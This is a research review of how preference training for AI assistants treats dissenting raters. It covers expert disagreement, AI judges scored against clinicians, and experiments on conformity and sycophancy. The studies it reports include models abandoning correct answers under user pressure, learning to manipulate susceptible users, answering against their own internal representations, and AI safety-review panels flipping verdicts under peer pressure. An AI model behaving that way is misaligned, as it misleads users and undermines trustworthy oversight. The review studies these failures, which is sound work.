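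The agreement figures may overstate the problem for preference training. The intraclass correlation used here falls when one rater is consistently stricter than another, even if they would rank the responses in the same order. If one psychiatrist scores two responses 4 and 5 and another scores them 2 and 3, they disagree on both scores but would prefer the same response. Jafari and colleagues didn't ask raters to choose between responses, but the interviews suggest that some choices would differ, for example between a safe but cold reply and a warmer one that carries some risk.

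The study also can't show how much of the disagreement came from each psychiatrist's own inconsistency, because nobody rated the same response twice. All three trained in the United States, and Jafari and colleagues present their findings as proof that such disagreement can occur, which other panels would need to confirm. They doubt that more discussion would resolve it, because the psychiatrists had already discussed the scales and each had a coherent reason for their scores. As one of them put it, "There's no blood test for a good response." *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) likewise treats disagreement among experts as something to study rather than remove from the data.

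Trusting the experts settles some disagreements between raters but not others. Pharmacists can determine whether two tablets interact, and others can check their answer. But whether an assistant must remind every distressed user that it isn't a professional depends partly on how much one values caution over keeping the conversation going. Many requests raise both kinds of question. Two pharmacists could agree about the interaction and still disagree about how alarming the warning should sound, and a reliability score based on agreement would count their disagreement as inaccuracy.

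### Clinicians and AI judges

When language models replace human raters, an expert may disagree with a whole panel of models. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) took 50 medical conversations from the public HealthBench collection and deleted the second half of the user's last message in each. Four models then responded to the shortened conversations. A response passed if it acknowledged the missing information, expressed suitable uncertainty or asked a clarifying question.

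The same four models then judged all 200 responses. Two independent clinicians and Afrasyab, who is also a physician, judged 50 of them without seeing the models' verdicts. They passed the following shares of those 50:

| Judge | Responses passed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% |
| More lenient clinician | 70% |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% |
| Afrasyab | 54% |
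| Stricter clinician | 52% |

All four AI judges were significantly more permissive than the stricter clinician, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more permissive than the lenient one. The two clinicians differed by 18 percentage points, more than the lenient one differed from any AI judge. The clinicians agreed on 74% of the responses, with a kappa of 0.47. A developer who had hired only the lenient clinician might have concluded that most of the AI judges were about right.

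Afrasyab suggests that both clinicians may have followed defensible policies. One could want an assistant to ask for missing details before advising, while the other could accept conditional advice if the assistant acknowledges its uncertainty. The pass mark doesn't distinguish these policies well, since a response with sensible conditional advice could still fail.

The clinicians rejected some responses that every AI judge had passed. All four judges passed 31 of the responses, but the stricter clinician rejected about a quarter of these and the more lenient one about a sixth. On another four responses, one AI judge dissented while the other three passed the response. The stricter clinician rejected all four and the more lenient one rejected two. This sample is far too small to show that lone AI dissenters are usually right, but a majority vote of the AI judges would have passed all four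 responses.

The method of deleting text was also crude. The sample of 50 responses came from 33 shortened messages, and 24 of these broke off in the middle of a word. Afrasyab judged that 14 were still answerable. On the 28 responses where important clinical information was missing, the AI judges passed 79% on average, while the two clinicians passed 46% and 68%. The AI judges' leniency therefore doesn't seem to come only from badly shortened messages, although Afrasyab selected these responses himself and his company funded the study.

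### Learning who knows what

Even when experts agree, a developer still has to find out which rater to trust on which question. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, set this out formally. They let a rater's reliability number k vary with the pair of answers, so that

P(rater prefers A to B) = σ( k(A, B) · (r(A) − r(B)) )

where r is the true score, which all the raters share. A pharmacist's k could then be high for medicines and near zero for poems. The training algorithm can't see these values, and the expertise problem is to choose raters and comparisons well without them.

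To measure how much the choice of teacher matters, Daniels-Koch and Freedman trained simple simulated agents to balance a pole or to walk. Four simulated teachers, each reliable in a different region, compared examples of the agents' behaviour. When the algorithm picked a teacher at random for each comparison, the agents' average final score was 396 for balancing and 259 for walking. When it always picked the most expert teacher, the scores rose to 756 and 890. The balancing scores varied widely across the five runs, so the improvement in walking is more convincing.

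Some comparisons had no expert because the two examples came from different teachers' regions. Similarly, if raters had to compare an answer containing a medical error with one containing a legal error, a pharmacist could judge only the first and a lawyer only the second. Choosing more similar examples to compare slightly improved the walking results, but it helped with balancing only when the algorithm also favoured comparisons on which its reward models disagreed.

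Daniels-Koch and Freedman set each simulated teacher's reliability themselves and gave those values to the algorithm. They point out that this isn't feasible with real people, whose expertise would have to be estimated. Such estimates can work under some conditions. REALM, which learns an expertise value for each rater while training the language model, ranked simulated raters in the right order in every test Ghiasvand and colleagues ran. It gave the rater who was right 90% of the time a value between 0.81 and 0.99 on question sets with more than two options, but only 0.28 on PIQA, which has two. Most preference comparisons also offer two options, so expertise may be hard to estimate from them too.

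*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a 2024 workshop paper, also builds raters' limitations into the reward model. It adjusts the Bradley–Terry model according to how well a rater's choice is likely to match what the rater values. If a lay rater wants accurate medical advice but can't recognise it, their vote for a confident answer is weak evidence that the answer is accurate. In a test where raters were likely to give unreliable feedback, the adjusted models gave more weight to factual accuracy than existing methods did.

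Developers can also look for capable people when hiring raters. Coyne notes that Anthropic's 2022 project chose raters mainly for how sophisticated and varied their conversations with the model were, and didn't filter them by agreement. This avoids rejecting experts because they dissent. But people can hold sophisticated conversations without knowing pharmacology, and under pooled training, a pharmacist hired this way would still have no more weight than any other rater.

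Better estimates of expertise would help most when raters want the same thing but differ in how well they can recognise it. Daniels-Koch and Freedman define expertise as the ability to judge reliably by one's own underlying preferences. By that definition, both psychiatrists could be perfect experts, even though one wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and the other thought it unnecessary. Both would deserve a high k on the same pair of responses and could still prefer different ones.

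## Whether a trained assistant distrusts people who disagree with the majority

A developer can outvote a dissenting rater, give her less weight or overrule her at release without the finished assistant learning to find dissenters less credible. To test directly whether an assistant learns this distrust, researchers would train a model on pooled ratings and then measure how it judges evaluators who disagree with their colleagues. A brief search found no such experiment, so the evidence is indirect. Some researchers have shown models the answers of invented groups, others have had simulated users object to a model's answer, and a few have repeated such tests on the same model at each stage of its training.

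### How a model could learn distrust

Pooled training drops the record of who gave each rating, but the prompt can still reveal the rater's identity. Raters sometimes write their own prompts, as they did when they held conversations with the model in Anthropic's 2022 project. A pharmacist might begin with "I dispense both of these every week", and that sentence stays in the data after the developer removes her name. If she also picks which answer is better, the reward model can learn that people who write like pharmacists prefer the warning.

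This would teach the model to please pharmacists rather than distrust them, but it could still harm patients. Suppose each of the ten raters in the drug case asked about the tablets in their own words and then judged the two answers. If the wording always revealed who was asking, the two pharmacists' votes would affect only the model's answers to prompts that sound like a pharmacist's. For prompts that sound like a patient's, all eight votes would favor reassurance over the warning.

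Williams and colleagues reported in 2024 that models trained on feedback from simulated users learned to manipulate the users who rewarded manipulation while behaving normally with others. This result concerns susceptible users and is not direct evidence about dissenters, but it shows that a model can learn to treat people differently when the conversation contains clues about them.

Leaked identities could produce distrust only if someone other than the writer rated the answers. For example, if lay raters judged the answers to the pharmacist's messages and preferred those that told her she was wrong, the model could learn to dismiss people who write like her.

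A model could also learn to distrust dissenters from its pretraining text, before anyone rates its answers. Forum threads, reviews and meeting minutes contain many disagreements, and the lone objector may usually be wrong on factual questions. A model that predicts such text well might learn to predict that lone objectors are wrong, although its training text also includes accounts of lone scientists and whistleblowers who were right.

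Raters could teach distrust more directly by preferring answers that side with a group against its one objector. Training an AI judge to predict majority labels also rewards agreement with the consensus, but the judge would learn nothing about people who dissent unless its input showed how each person voted.

### What conformity and sycophancy predict

Researchers use "conformity" for a shift towards what a group says, whereas sycophancy favours the person the model is talking to. The two often lead to the same answer, but they come apart when the user is the lone dissenter. The table shows what each would predict if three colleagues think the tablets are safe together and a fourth disagrees:

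| The user's position | Conformity | Sycophancy | Learned distrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the three | Sides with the three | Sides with the three | Discounts the fourth colleague's reason |
| Is the fourth colleague | Sides with the three | Sides with the user | Discounts the user's reason |
| Only reports the dispute | Sides with the three | No prediction | Discounts the fourth colleague's reason |

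An assistant can side with three colleagues against a fourth without distrusting the fourth. If each colleague is right 70% of the time and they err independently, a three-to-one split favours the majority's view by about 5.4 to 1, even when every colleague's view has equal weight. Distrust would mean giving the fourth colleague's view less weight than the others'.

*Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) distinguishes informational conformity, in which other people's answers serve as evidence, from normative conformity, which comes from social pressure. Most experiments use questions with correct answers, and the paper notes that such studies tend to treat conformity as a way of combining information. A model that changes its answer in these experiments could be weighing evidence, whether badly or well.

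### Following a unanimous group

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to match the lengths of lines after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. Participants went along with the actors on about 32% of these trials. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Conformity in Large Language Models*, adapted the experiment to four open models. They placed each model last in a written dialogue, after every other participant had given the same wrong answer. All the models conformed to some extent, and were more likely to do so on questions where they were initially less confident.

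Newer models also follow groups. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) tested six, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model filled the blank in each of ten sentences 100 times, to measure how often it used each word on its own. It was then offered pairs of words alongside two fillers, first without other choices shown and then with the choices of up to ten invented participants. The participants always chose whichever word of the pair the model had chosen less often.

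When ten participants gave a word the model sometimes used unprompted, the share of trials in which the model chose that word rose by an average of 49 percentage points. The rise ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. For words the model had never used, the rise was 30 points when the meaning was close to that of the model's favourite word, 24 when it was moderately close, and zero when it was distant. Following the group was often harmless in this test, since several words could fit a blank. The models hardly ever followed the group to a word that changed the sentence's meaning.

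A group's answer also appears in the prompt many times, and repetition alone could influence a model. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, tested this by removing the group. Six open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters answered multiple-choice questions, saw a block of inserted text and answered again. In the main conditions, the text asserted the same wrong answer six times, and only the supposed source changed:

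| Inserted text | Correct answers that became wrong |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| Six assertions with no speaker | 66.5% |
| Six assertions from numbered people | 57.4% |
| Six assertions from named, chatty peers | 66.8% |
| Six assertions from a panel of experts | 79.4% |

Six lines reading "The answer is X" changed about two thirds of the correct answers, even though there was no person to conform to. Labelling the lines "Person 1" and so on reduced the effect slightly, while attributing them to the expert panel increased it by 13 points. When the lines gave the right answer, they corrected 63% of the models' wrong answers. When they gave an option that didn't exist, such as "(E)" on a question with four options, only 15% of correct answers became wrong.

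Hu and Qu acknowledge that removing the speaker, as their control does, doesn't remove every reason to update, because a model may treat an unattributed assertion as evidence. The finding still matters for dissent. In a three-to-one dispute, the majority's answer usually appears three times and the dissenter's once, so a model could favour the majority because of the repetition alone, even if it doesn't tend to rate the people differently. Hu and Qu also found that repeating one line could be more persuasive than attributing the same answer to additional speakers.

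### When someone breaks the consensus

Asch also found that when one other person gave the correct answer, people followed the wrong majority on only about 5.5% of trials. Zhu and colleagues found that adding one participant who gave a different wrong answer also made language models less likely to follow the majority, especially the models that had conformed most.

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, found that the effect of a dissenter depended on group labels. They tested 12 open models on nine sets of questions, including a written version of Asch's lines. Seven peers gave the same wrong answer, and the prompt told the model which group it and the peers belonged to. The groups were either arbitrary (Blue and Green), AI systems and humans, or different families of AI model. Without any labels, the models adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time. With labels,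 the averages were:

| Group giving the wrong answer | No dissenter | Correct dissenter from the model's group | Correct dissenter from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own group | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| The other group | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

When the model's own group was wrong, a correct dissenter from that group made almost no difference, and a correct outsider made the model more likely to follow the group. The second result resembles distrust of a dissenter, but a correct dissenter from the model's own group helped slightly when outsiders were wrong, so the models weren't discounting everyone who disagreed with a majority. Mentioning a second group may instead have made the model's own group more prominent. The experiment measured only which answer the model chose, so it can't distinguish a low opinion of the dissenter from a stronger pull towards the majority.

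Human majorities were an exception to the pattern for outsiders. The models followed a wrong majority only 4.2% of the time when it came from the other arbitrary group, and 6.9% of the time when it came from another model family. They followed a wrong human majority 11.8% of the time, which is not significantly different from the 13.3% without labels. In the same test, they followed AI majorities 17.4% of the time.

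Soffer and colleagues suggest that alignment training may have rewarded deference to human input, which would offset the usual tendency to discount outsiders. They also offer a simpler explanation, that the models may already assume unlabelled participants in a study are human. Their main results don't include models from before preference training, so those results can't show which explanation is right.

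Asking the models to reason step by step before answering halved conformity to an unlabelled majority, from 13.3% to 6.7%, and most of the differences between groups were no longer significant. Conformity to a wrong majority of outsiders still fell, to 3.9%, when a member of the model's own group dissented. The larger group effects may therefore apply mainly to assistants that answer immediately.

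### Changing an answer without losing the premise

A model that goes along with a group may still compute the fact that led it to its first answer. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) studied this with questions that require an unstated intermediate fact. To name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located, for example, a model has to work out that the country is Spain. The model first answered alone. Three scripted peers then all gave the answer to a different question, such as Rome, and the model answered again, with nobody having mentioned Spain or Italy.

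Qwen3.5-4B changed 8% of its correct answers to the peers' answer, Gemma-4-E4B 25%, Qwen3.6-27B 39% and Llama-3.1-8B 90%. The researchers then examined each model's internal activity as it began its second answer, using a Jacobian lens, which translates that activity into the words the model is disposed to produce. In the cases where a model had switched to the peers' answer, they measured how often the original intermediate fact was among the 100 highest-ranked word pieces, and subtracted the rate for an unrelated fact of the same kind.

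The difference was 0.85 for Qwen3.5-4B, 0.22 for Qwen3.6-27B and 0.24 for Gemma, but only 0.03 for Llama. In the first three, "Spain" was often still present internally while the model answered "Rome". "Spain" might have come from the model's earlier answer, Madrid, so the researchers repeated the test with that answer hidden. All four models then showed the effect, with differences between 0.25 and 0.43. Hiding the answer also made Qwen3.5-4B much more compliant, raising the share of changed answers from 8% to 89%.

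Ni and Zou call what they found a represented premise, not a belief. The models that switched to the peers' answer represented both the original premise and the country behind that answer at the same time. Adding the original premise's signal to the models' activity restored the original answer only in the two Qwen models.

In this experiment the model itself is the dissenter, so the results don't show how it would judge a dissenting person. But they do show that a model's final answer doesn't reliably reflect what it has computed. An assistant that endorses three colleagues' view of the tablets might still internally represent the interaction that the fourth colleague described.

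### Panels of AI reviewers

When a panel of AI models helps to judge other models' answers, a model can drop its dissenting judgement before the vote to conform with its peers. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, had six open models classify items from six datasets, with 200 items each, as safe or unsafe. Each model judged an item alone and then again after a message from six invented peers, who either asserted the wrong label or abstained. The panel flagged an item if at least four of the six models called it unsafe.

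| Condition | Harmless items flagged by the average reviewer | Harmless items flagged by the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers judge alone | 36.4% | 21.6% |
| Peers abstain | 56.5% | 43.0% |
| Peers wrongly say "unsafe" | 87.5% | 100% |

Voting reduced errors in the first two conditions because reviewers were often wrong about different items. It increased errors once the shared message had pushed most reviewers towards the same mistake. The message raised each reviewer's error rate so much that even reviewers who erred independently would almost always have produced a wrong majority. A reviewer that had correctly judged an item harmless could therefore change its verdict before the vote.

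The effect depended heavily on which label the peers gave. Reviewers switched their verdict 75.3% of the time when peers contradicted it with "unsafe", compared with 16.8% when peers contradicted it with "safe". The two figures cover different mixes of items and reviewers, but a general tendency to follow groups wouldn't by itself explain such a large gap. In another test, a single peer asserting the wrong label raised the rate of switching to "unsafe" by about 12 points, and much of the total increase came before the peers asserting that label formed a majority.

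A single opinion could also reverse a correct warning. When one supposed senior authority called harmful material safe, Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 99.4% of its correct verdicts and Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 75.8%, while Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B abandoned none. Whether a dissenting pharmacist's credentials help her might therefore depend on which assistant she uses, but no majority opposed the authority in this test.

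### Whether preference training is the cause

Almost all of these experiments tested finished models. To show that preference training caused a behaviour, researchers need to test the same model before and after that training. Zhu and colleagues compared base models, which had only learned to predict text, with instruction-tuned versions, and found that instruction tuning reduced conformity in all four model families. This is evidence against the idea that later training creates conformity, but the comparison covers several training stages and doesn't isolate preference training.

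*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 versions of open models from five families, including some from before and after DPO. As well as counting changed answers, it measured two quantities from the model's probabilities. The lead is the log probability of the model's own answer minus the log probability of the suggested answer. The push is how much a suggestion reduces that lead. The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead.

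Counting changed answers can mislead when training alters the lead, which is the log of the ratio between the probabilities of the model's own answer and the suggested one. If a base model gives its own answer 50% and the suggested one 25%, the lead is log 2, or 0.69, and a push that reduces the lead by 1 changes the answer. If the finished model gives them 90% and 5%, the lead is log 18, or 2.89, so even a push of 2 doesn't change the answer. Yao and colleagues found that later training increased leads by a factor of about two to twenty. Larger leads could also explain the lower conformity that Zhu and colleagues saw after instruction tuning, because they counted answers.

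*It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) provides related evidence on users who challenged a model's answer. Averaged across datasets, models gave way 10.6 to 27.5 percentage points more often when they had been uncertain of their original answer. An objection may therefore succeed because the model had little confidence in its answer, not because it gives the user's opinion extra weight.

Yao and colleagues varied who suggested an answer before the model responded. In every base model, a professor had more influence than a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". Even this stranger made the suggested answer more likely, as did a sentence that merely mentioned the answer. A user who insisted on an answer generally had more influence than a professor who stated it. The researchers made ten comparisons on four question sets and checked whether the sources had the same order of influence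 in each base model and in the finished models trained from it. The order matched in 196 of 200 cases. Later training often widened the differences, but the ranking came from learning to predict text.

The results were different when the user objected after the model had answered. When the user said "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their answers. The post-trained models gave up more than half of the answers they held least firmly, and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly. When the user named another answer, the post-trained models switched to it on 61% to 100% of questions, compared with 12% to 52% when the same sentence came before the question.

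In these conversations, the user disagreed only with the assistant, and there was no majority on either side. The finished models gave in to the user more easily than the base models, which fits sycophancy and counts against a general distrust of people who object. But preference training did not consistently cause this. In the Tülu 3 family, the version trained to imitate example answers gave in most often, and DPO then lowered the rate. In the OLMo 2 family, the rate rose at each training stage. None of these tests had a user object to a reported majority view, where conformity and sycophancy predict different answers.

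Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three families of open models on three measures of sycophancy. The table shows each score in per cent after imitation of example answers and then after preference training:

| Behaviour | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a correct answer when the user objects | 53.4 → 48.0 | 60.5 → 63.8 | 50.9 → 45.1 |
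| Agreeing with the user's stated opinion | 91.8 → 91.8 | 79.6 → 81.8 | 84.8 → 92.0 |
| Excessive validation, vagueness or acceptance of the user's premise | 76.6 → 74.2 | 83.9 → 87.9 | 74.5 → 73.7 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The largest late increase in agreement with users' opinions was in OLMo 3, from 81.8% to 93.5%. It came from a later stage of reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards, which doesn't require raters' preferences.

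The example answers may carry the influence of earlier preference training, because other companies' preference-trained models wrote many of them. Yang and colleagues can't trace this influence because the companies haven't released their training details. All three models in the study are also small.

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a much larger effect of preference training in OLMo 3 7B. They asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study had answered correctly, then challenged the answers in 11 ways. The model gave up 12% of its correct answers before DPO and 32% after. Yang and colleagues found a rise of only 3.3 points in the same model, but they used mathematical and medical questions with increasingly elaborate objections. The model already gave up more than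 60% of its correct answers under those objections before DPO, which left less room for an increase.

The change that Blank and colleagues measured did not come from people's opinions. In half of OLMo 3's main preference data, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every preferred answer, and a small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected answer. For most of the rest, GPT-4.1 chose between answers from 23 models. Qwen3-32B gave way to users 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. Almost no examples in the data showed a user correcting the assistant on a fact, and in the few that did, both answers went along with a reasonable request.

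The transfer follows from how DPO works. When one model writes all the preferred answers and another writes all the rejected ones, the reward that best fits the data is the log of the ratio of the two models' probabilities for an answer. DPO therefore pushes the student towards whatever the first model does more often than the second, including behaviour that isn't visible in any single pair.

Blank and colleagues trained 15 students on pairs of answers written by different combinations of models. The logarithm of the ratio between the two writers' rates of giving way accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates. A student trained with Qwen3-32B's answers as the preferred ones gave up 35% of its correct answers, compared with 0.6% when the labels were swapped and the text stayed the same.

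A model could conceivably learn to distrust dissenters in the same way. If the writer of the preferred answers dismissed lone objectors more often than the writer of the rejected ones, a student model might learn to dismiss them too, even if the training data contained no disputes and no human rater had ever been outvoted. Blank and colleagues measured only whether students gave way to users, so their experiments did not test this.

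## How to measure whether dissent is discounted

Under-counting, down-weighting and learned distrust occur at different points, so each needs its own measurement. Researchers can measure under-counting by changing votes and recording how far the output moves. Measuring down-weighting requires comparing the weight a rater receives with how often that rater is right. Measuring learned distrust requires showing a finished model the same objection from different people.

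### Changing one vote

If one of the eight lay raters in the drug case switches from the reassuring answer A to the warning B, the vote moves from 8–2 to 7–3 and B's share rises by 10 percentage points. The influence of that vote is the rise in B's probability in the output divided by those 10 points. An influence of 1 means that the output moved as far as the votes did, and 0 means that it didn't move.

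A reward model fitted to all ten votes now predicts that 70% of raters prefer A instead of 80%, an influence of 1. The majority label is still A, an influence of 0. For the optimal policy with an indifferent reference model and β at 0.1, the odds of A fall from 4¹⁰ to (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,800 to 1. A's probability falls by only 0.02 points, an influence of 0.002. The table shows A's probability as more raters switch:

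| Change in the vote | Reward model fitted to all votes | Majority label | Optimal policy, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–2 to 7–3 | 80% → 70% | 100% → 100% | 99.9999% → 99.98% |
| 7–3 to 6–4 | 70% → 60% | 100% → 100% | 99.98% → 98.3% |
| 6–4 to 5–5 | 60% → 50% | 100% → 50% (tie broken at random) | 98.3% → 50% |

The last vote moves the policy by 48 points, an influence of 4.8. As ten raters switch one at a time from A to B, A's probability falls from 100% to 0% in every column, so the average influence is always 1. An average over all splits can't reveal under-counting, so researchers should report influence separately for lopsided and close votes.

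They should also calculate the policy's probabilities directly instead of counting sampled answers. The first switch makes B about 200 times more common, but B would still probably not appear in a sample of 1,000 answers.

In real training, one vote among tens of thousands has less effect than the random variation between training runs. A practical test is to switch 10% of the votes on a whole class of questions, such as those about drug interactions, and train several models with the change and several without it. The researcher then compares their outputs on new questions of the same kind.

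### Comparing a finished model with its raters

Retraining is expensive, and outsiders can't retrain a closed model. *The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that requires only a model's probabilities and a dataset with several human labels per item. It measures the share of items on which the model makes a ghost prediction, meaning it picks a label that no human rater chose.

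The method also estimates which raters the model most resembles. For each item a rater labelled, it calculates a non-conformity score, which measures the mismatch between the model's prediction and the rater's label. The quartiles of these scores give three numbers for each rater. Lai and colleagues derive three numbers for the model from its ghost predictions and compare the two sets by the angle between them.

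The researchers tested four Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on four datasets about abusive language. One dataset had a balanced mix of raters from around the world. For ten demographic groups in that dataset, they calculated the share of each group's raters who were among the quarter of raters nearest to the model. This share would be about 25% if group membership made no difference. When they built the model's profile from the other three datasets, the share ranged from 21–22% for men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa to 28–29% for women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania.

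The young African men were the largest group, with 169 raters, so a shortage of raters doesn't explain their distance from the models. Lai and colleagues suspect a bias in pretraining text. However, the gap is modest, since the share in a random group of 169 would typically differ from 25% by about three percentage points. The pattern also changed when the researchers built the profiles from the same dataset as the raters. In that version, 27% of these men were in the quarter of raters nearest to one Llama model.

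The method measures how far a model is from its raters, but a model can also be far from people whose votes it never trained on. Looking for ghost predictions also misses ordinary under-counting. In the drug case, some raters chose A and others chose B, so neither answer would count as a ghost prediction, even if the assistant reassured every patient.

### How many raters to ask

Measuring under-counting requires enough raters for the minority view to appear. If 20% of the rater pool would choose the warning, a random sample of three raters would miss that view 51% of the time, a sample of five 33% and a sample of ten 11%. Even a sample of ten would match the pool exactly, splitting 8–2, only 30% of the time.

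Benchmark builders commonly collect three to five ratings per item. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn et al., 2025) tested whether a fixed budget is better spent on more raters or more items. The researchers fitted a simulator to five sets of real ratings on subjects such as toxic comments and chatbot safety. They used it to generate answers for two models, one that matched the raters' spread of opinion and one that was slightly worse, and checked whether a statistical test could distinguish them.

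For every dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough on at least one measure of performance, but the successful design with the fewest total ratings almost always had more than ten raters per item. Extra raters helped most with measures that compare the full spread of answers. Under-counting dissent misrepresents that spread, so a benchmark with three raters per item is poorly suited to detecting it.

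The simulation treated the ratings of different items as independent, although one person usually rates many items. If the same two pharmacists cast every dissenting vote on 100 questions, the 200 dissenting votes represent the views of only two people. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) accounted for this by tracking raters across items.

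One of their datasets had 350 chatbot conversations, all rated by the same 123 people. On a measure of the average gap between two spreads of opinion, the number of raters per conversation in the successful design with the fewest total ratings rose from 40 to 100. For toxic comments, which people had rated in batches of 20, the number of raters per comment rose from 9 to 20, and the total number of ratings doubled from 500 to 1,000. These figures are approximate because the researchers tried only widely spaced numbers of raters above ten.

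Two earlier studies reach different conclusions about whether to collect more ratings per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that one rating on each of many documents gave more stable rankings of systems than two ratings on each of half as many. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that as many as 100 responses per item could make better use of a fixed budget. The first study compared single ratings only with double ratings, and was designed to rank systems. Rankings based on average scores benefit from a wide range of documents, but estimating how many people dissent on a question requires many people to answer it.

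### Checking weights against verified answers

To detect down-weighting, a researcher needs some items whose correct answers don't come from the raters. For drug interactions, the answers could come from a pharmacology reference. The researcher mixes these items into the raters' ordinary work and compares each rater's accuracy on them with the weight the training procedure gives that rater. If, among equally accurate raters, those who disagree with others more often receive lower weights, the procedure is penalising dissent.

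In the earlier Dawid–Skene example, the two pharmacists correctly dissented on 20 of the 100 pairs. If everyone was right about the other 80, the pharmacists were right every time and the lay raters 80% of the time, yet each lay rater had a weight of 4.60 and each pharmacist 1.39. Calculating the weights from verified accuracies would swap them.

The result depends on which items the researcher verifies. A set drawn only from the 80 agreed pairs would give all ten raters a perfect score, so it couldn't show that the weights were wrong. The set must therefore include enough disputed items in each subject. With only 25 items, a rater who is right 80% of the time could easily score anywhere between 64% and 96%. This comparison doesn't work for questions of taste, because they have no independently correct answers.

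### Allowing for strict raters

When raters give scores instead of choosing between answers, one may disagree with the others simply by being stricter. Exam boards face the same problem with essay markers, and psychometricians have developed models that estimate a marker's severity separately from the quality of the essay. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, applied one of these, the many-facet Rasch model, to ratings of AI systems. For any two neighbouring scores k−1 and k, the model assumes that

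log( P(score k) / P(score k−1) ) = θ − δ − ρ − τ

where θ is the quality of the answer, δ is how hard it is to score well on the criterion, and ρ is the rater's severity. The threshold τ describes how readily that rater moves from one score to the next, which allows for people who avoid the ends of the scale. If one rater's severity is 1 point higher than another's, the odds that the stricter rater gives the higher of two neighbouring scores are 2.7 times lower.

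This model corrects a strict rater's scores without reducing the rater's weight, but it needs strict and lenient raters to score some of the same answers. If each group scores a separate set, the model can't distinguish worse answers from harsher raters.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish used a public OpenAI dataset in which 15 trained raters scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 7 on four qualities. Three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. T5 had the highest raw average among the AI systems. After the adjustment, two systems trained on human feedback moved ahead of both T5 and the human-written summaries.

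The dataset has no independent standard for deciding which ranking is right. The researchers also fitted the model to each system separately because they couldn't estimate a joint version, and scores from separate fits don't automatically share a scale. The example shows that adjusting for severity can change a ranking, but not that the new ranking is more accurate.

A pharmacist who lowers an answer's score for an error that others miss may look like a severe rater. Adjusting for severity would then raise her scores for safe and dangerous answers alike. She would still rate the dangerous ones lower, but the adjustment would weaken her warning about them. Constant severity doesn't affect which of two answers a rater prefers, because it lowers both scores equally.

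### Distinguishing a stable view from noise

Without verified answers, a researcher can still check whether a dissenting rater would dissent again. The simplest check repeats a comparison later, with the two answers in the opposite order. A rater who chooses B with probability p makes the same choice both times with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

A rater who sees the same comparison twice has a 50% chance of giving the same answer both times if they click at random, and a 90.5% chance if they prefer one response 95% of the time. If the researcher repeats ten disputed comparisons with the responses in reverse order and accepts raters who match themselves at least eight times, about 94% of the consistent raters will pass, compared with 5% of random clickers. Reversing the order catches raters who always click on the left, since they would otherwise match themselves every time.

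The two judgements should also come from different working sessions, because a rater who is tired throughout one session might repeat a choice that day and make a different one the next morning. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes auditing how working conditions change an individual rater's judgements.

Rewording a question tests whether a judgement depends on the question's meaning or only on its wording. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for inconsistent judgements in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people had scored chatbots' replies. In PluriHarms, they had scored how harmful requests to an AI were, on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers counted one person's scores for two very similar items as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points, which happened in 20% of such pairs in PRISM and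 36% in PluriHarms.

Some raters in PRISM scored the same reply more than once. One gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers examined 44 pairs of scores that differed by at least 15 points. They classified 57% as non-attitudes, meaning answers from people with no real opinion, and 32% as preferences constructed on the spot. An example of the latter is a rater who gave 87 and then 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Because these percentages cover only inconsistent scores, they don't show how common non-attitudes are among all ratings.

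PluriHarms showed that wording affects ratings. One rater scored a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 and a differently worded request for the same thing at 0. Across three pairs of equivalent requests, 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

In PluriHarms, filtering out the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average, so besides random noise, the filter also removed votes from people who tended to judge requests less harmful.

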